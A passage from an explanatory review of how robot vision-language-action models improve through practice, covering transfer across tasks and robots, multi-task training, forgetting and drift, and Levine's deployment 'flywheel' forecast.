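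The comparison puts copying at somewhat of a disadvantage because a planning program produced the demonstrations, which probably contained none of the fumbles and recoveries found in human ones. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that planned demonstrations may be less varied than human ones.

### New tasks

Evidence of transfer to new tasks is weaker. When Korniak and colleagues repeated their experiment on LIBERO, where the tasks differ much more than picking up different objects, practice only made the robot forget. *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories* (2026) also reports a negative result on LIBERO. After the imitation stage, π0.5 practised on the training scenes and instructions, but its success on two tests of generalisation, Swap and Task, changed by at most 4 points.

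Huang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Sharing Corrections across Tasks*, had more success with a VLA whose weights stayed fixed. They trained one small network to correct its movements on many simulated tasks, then tested it on 18 tasks that the network had never practised. The VLA alone succeeded 23.3 per cent of the time on these. The number of practised tasks made an enormous difference:

| Tasks practised | Failures turned into successes (% of attempts) | Successes turned into failures (% of attempts) | Resulting success rate (%) |
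|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 22.8 | 1.0 |
| 16 | 15.8 | 16.5 | about 23 |
| 112 | 36.8 | 10.2 | 50.0 |

Training on two tasks produced a network that succeeded 93.5 per cent of the time on those two, but it badly damaged performance on nearly all the others. Training on sixteen tasks was just enough to avoid an overall loss in performance. Two other designs, also trained on 112 tasks, reached success rates of 53.7 and 57.6 per cent.

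These gains look larger than they are. The correction network makes the VLA replan after every five movements instead of its usual eight. When replanning after every eight, the VLA alone succeeded 41.2 per cent of the time, and practice added 7 to 17 percentage points to that figure. The VLA had also learned the 18 tasks from demonstrations, so they were new only to the correction network.

Some of what transferred was very simple. When Huang and colleagues replaced the varying corrections of the design in the table with a single average correction, success fell by only about 3 points, which could be chance. That network had mostly learned to offset a general fault in the VLA's movements. The other two designs lost 12 and 18 points in the same test, so their corrections depended on the scene. Giving any of the networks the wrong instruction made almost no difference. Practice seems to have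 improved how the robot moves but not its understanding of what to do.

There is some evidence from outside robotics that reinforcement learning generalises better than learning to copy examples. *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (2025) trained language and vision models on a card game and a navigation task, then changed the rules or the images. The models trained by reinforcement handled the changes, while those trained on examples appeared to have memorised the original rules. But *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) proposes closing the gap by filtering the examples, so the choice of data may explain part of the advantage. Adapting to a new rule in a card game doesn't require a new physical skill, so these results provide little evidence about whether a robot that can insert a plug will be better at folding a shirt.

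### New robots

None of these studies of transfer moved a practised policy to a different type of robot, though the design of some VLAs makes it possible for a gain to spread between types. Levine told Heater (2026), in *Sergey Levine on Why Real-World Data Will Define Physical AI*, that Physical Intelligence's model outputs a list of about 38 numbers for every robot, with zeros for any joints that a robot lacks. The model receives no input naming the robot it controls and infers this from the camera images. Sharing one set of weights helps robots benefit from each other's demonstrations, but it could also let practice on one robot disrupt the performance of another.

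### Practising many tasks together

Developers can avoid relying on transfer by having one model practise every task it will need to do. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) did this in *Learning while Deploying*, using 16 real two-armed robots and eight tasks, including restocking a freezer, brewing tea and packing shoes. The robots shared one VLA, which a central server updated while they worked. Four hours of practice produced about 60 robot-hours of data, or seven and a half per task on average.

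The average score across the eight tasks reached 95 per cent. On the four long tasks, which earned partial credit for each step, it was 91 per cent, compared with 79 per cent before the online practice and 68 per cent for a model that had only copied demonstrations. The team's version of RECAP scored 77 per cent. All eight tasks were part of practice, so the result shows that one model can hold several improved skills, but not that practising any task helped with another. People judged the outcomes and took over when a robot needed help.

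Joint practice can also reduce computation. Korniak and colleagues found that 16 separate runs needed 2.9 times as many weight updates as one run on all 16 tasks for a similar improvement, though the models trained on single tasks ended up slightly better.

### Forgetting and drift

Forgetting happens because a VLA uses the same weights for every task. Let $J_A$ and $J_B$ be the average rewards on tasks $A$ and $B$, $\theta$ the weights and $\eta$ a small step size. If the robot practises only $A$, one update changes its performance on $B$ according to

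$$J_B(\theta+\eta\nabla J_A)\approx J_B(\theta)+\eta\,\nabla J_A\cdot\nabla J_B$$

The last term is positive if both tasks benefit from similar changes to the weights, as tasks with bottles and cans may. It is negative if they need opposite changes, in which case every update on $A$ reduces skill at $B$. Practice on $A$ produces no data about $B$, so nothing corrects this decline.

Updating fewer weights limits how much worse a model gets on unfamiliar objects. When Korniak and colleagues fine-tuned the whole VLA on successful attempts at 64 tasks, it became 10.6 points worse on these objects. When they updated only the part that generates movements, it became 2.2 points worse but improved much less on the tasks it practised.

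Another remedy is replay, which mixes stored data from old tasks into the new training. In one of Huang and colleagues' designs, replay more than doubled the correction network's retained success on old tasks without lowering success on the new one. *Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2026) found that strong pre-training and a small amount of replay may be enough to limit forgetting when a VLA learns tasks in sequence. Humanoid's robot also kept its ability to choose the left or right arm on request, though it had not practised this.

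Repeated updates can lower success even on the tasks being practised. Guo, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Parameter-Efficient Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning for Vision-Language-Action Models*, found that the same learning rate changed a policy's behaviour up to 3.2 times as much late in training as at the start. Once the changes became too large, success fell. They measured how far each update shifted the policy's choice of actions and adjusted the learning rate to keep that shift constant. Average success rose from 50.0 to about 71 per cent on 50 simulated tasks, and from 80.1 to about 96 per cent on another set of 90. The method updated less than half a per cent of the weights and performed as well as updating all of them.

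Humanoid ran into a stranger kind of drift with its VLA, which plans each chunk of movements while the robot is still carrying out the previous one. Each new chunk therefore has to begin by copying the end of the old one. The reward depended only on the movements the robot carried out, and the copies gradually became inaccurate during practice. Each inaccurate copy became part of the input for the next chunk. In long runs, the arm that wasn't doing the task slowly drifted away, and eventually training broke down. Humanoid fixed this by adding a penalty for inaccurate copies.

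### Levine's flywheel

Levine told Patel in September 2025, in *Fully autonomous robots are much closer than you think*, that he expects robots to improve mostly after people start using them. Once a robot is useful enough to deploy, its work produces experience that improves the model, and the better model can do more work. Developers call this a flywheel. Levine compared it with coding assistants, which began by completing single functions and were given more responsibility as they improved.

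He hoped that within "one or two" years a robot would be doing something people wanted, well enough for real use. His median estimate for a robot that can run a household by itself was five years, or 2030.

Patel objected that companies had already deployed language models widely without any obvious flywheel. Levine replied that people were already running one by hand, since developers study what their models do and change them. He thought robots had a small advantage because their mistakes are easier to see. A person who gets a wrong answer from a chatbot may never notice, but a badly folded T-shirt is obvious, and someone working beside the robot has a reason to help it.

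The argument needs four conditions, and by late 2026 they held to different degrees.

The condition that first deployments be useful held for narrow jobs. In May 2026, Levine still described his company's deployments as experiments, such as a robot that assembled boxes for a chocolate factory across the street. In October, Physical Intelligence showed an autonomous wheel loader, built by its partner Actor, filling a dump truck in a commercial deployment with nobody in the cab. That was 13 months after the forecast, so his hope for a first useful robot seems to have come true on time.

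Outcome labels were available where success is easy to check. Humanoid used an automatic reward for picking up metal rings, but people scored the attempts of Wang and colleagues' robots. The company plans to treat each intervention by a supervisor as a sign of failure, which would produce labels without extra work. Judging success is harder in more complex jobs. Levine told Heater about a robot that washed a plate, dropped it on the floor and put it away without washing it again. A detector that checked only whether the plate was in the rack would have counted that as a success.

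Laboratories had data flowing back from their own fleets, including the robots in *Learning from Fleet Experience*. *SOP* (2026) describes a system in which robots send their attempts to a server and receive updated weights, and Wang and colleagues built on it. But Physical Intelligence's customers were still improving their robots by hand, and only as fast as their staff could record new demonstrations.

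Transfer was the weakest of the conditions. Gains from practice carried over to similar objects and new rooms, mostly in simulation and mostly after broad practice. There was little sign that they carried over to different tasks.

The first and last conditions also conflict. A robot is easiest to deploy on a repetitive job, such as folding the same box all day, but Levine said that for some repetitive tasks, more than a few hours of experience may be of little value to the model. He prefers jobs that the robot does fairly well but sometimes gets wrong in ways that are hard to predict.
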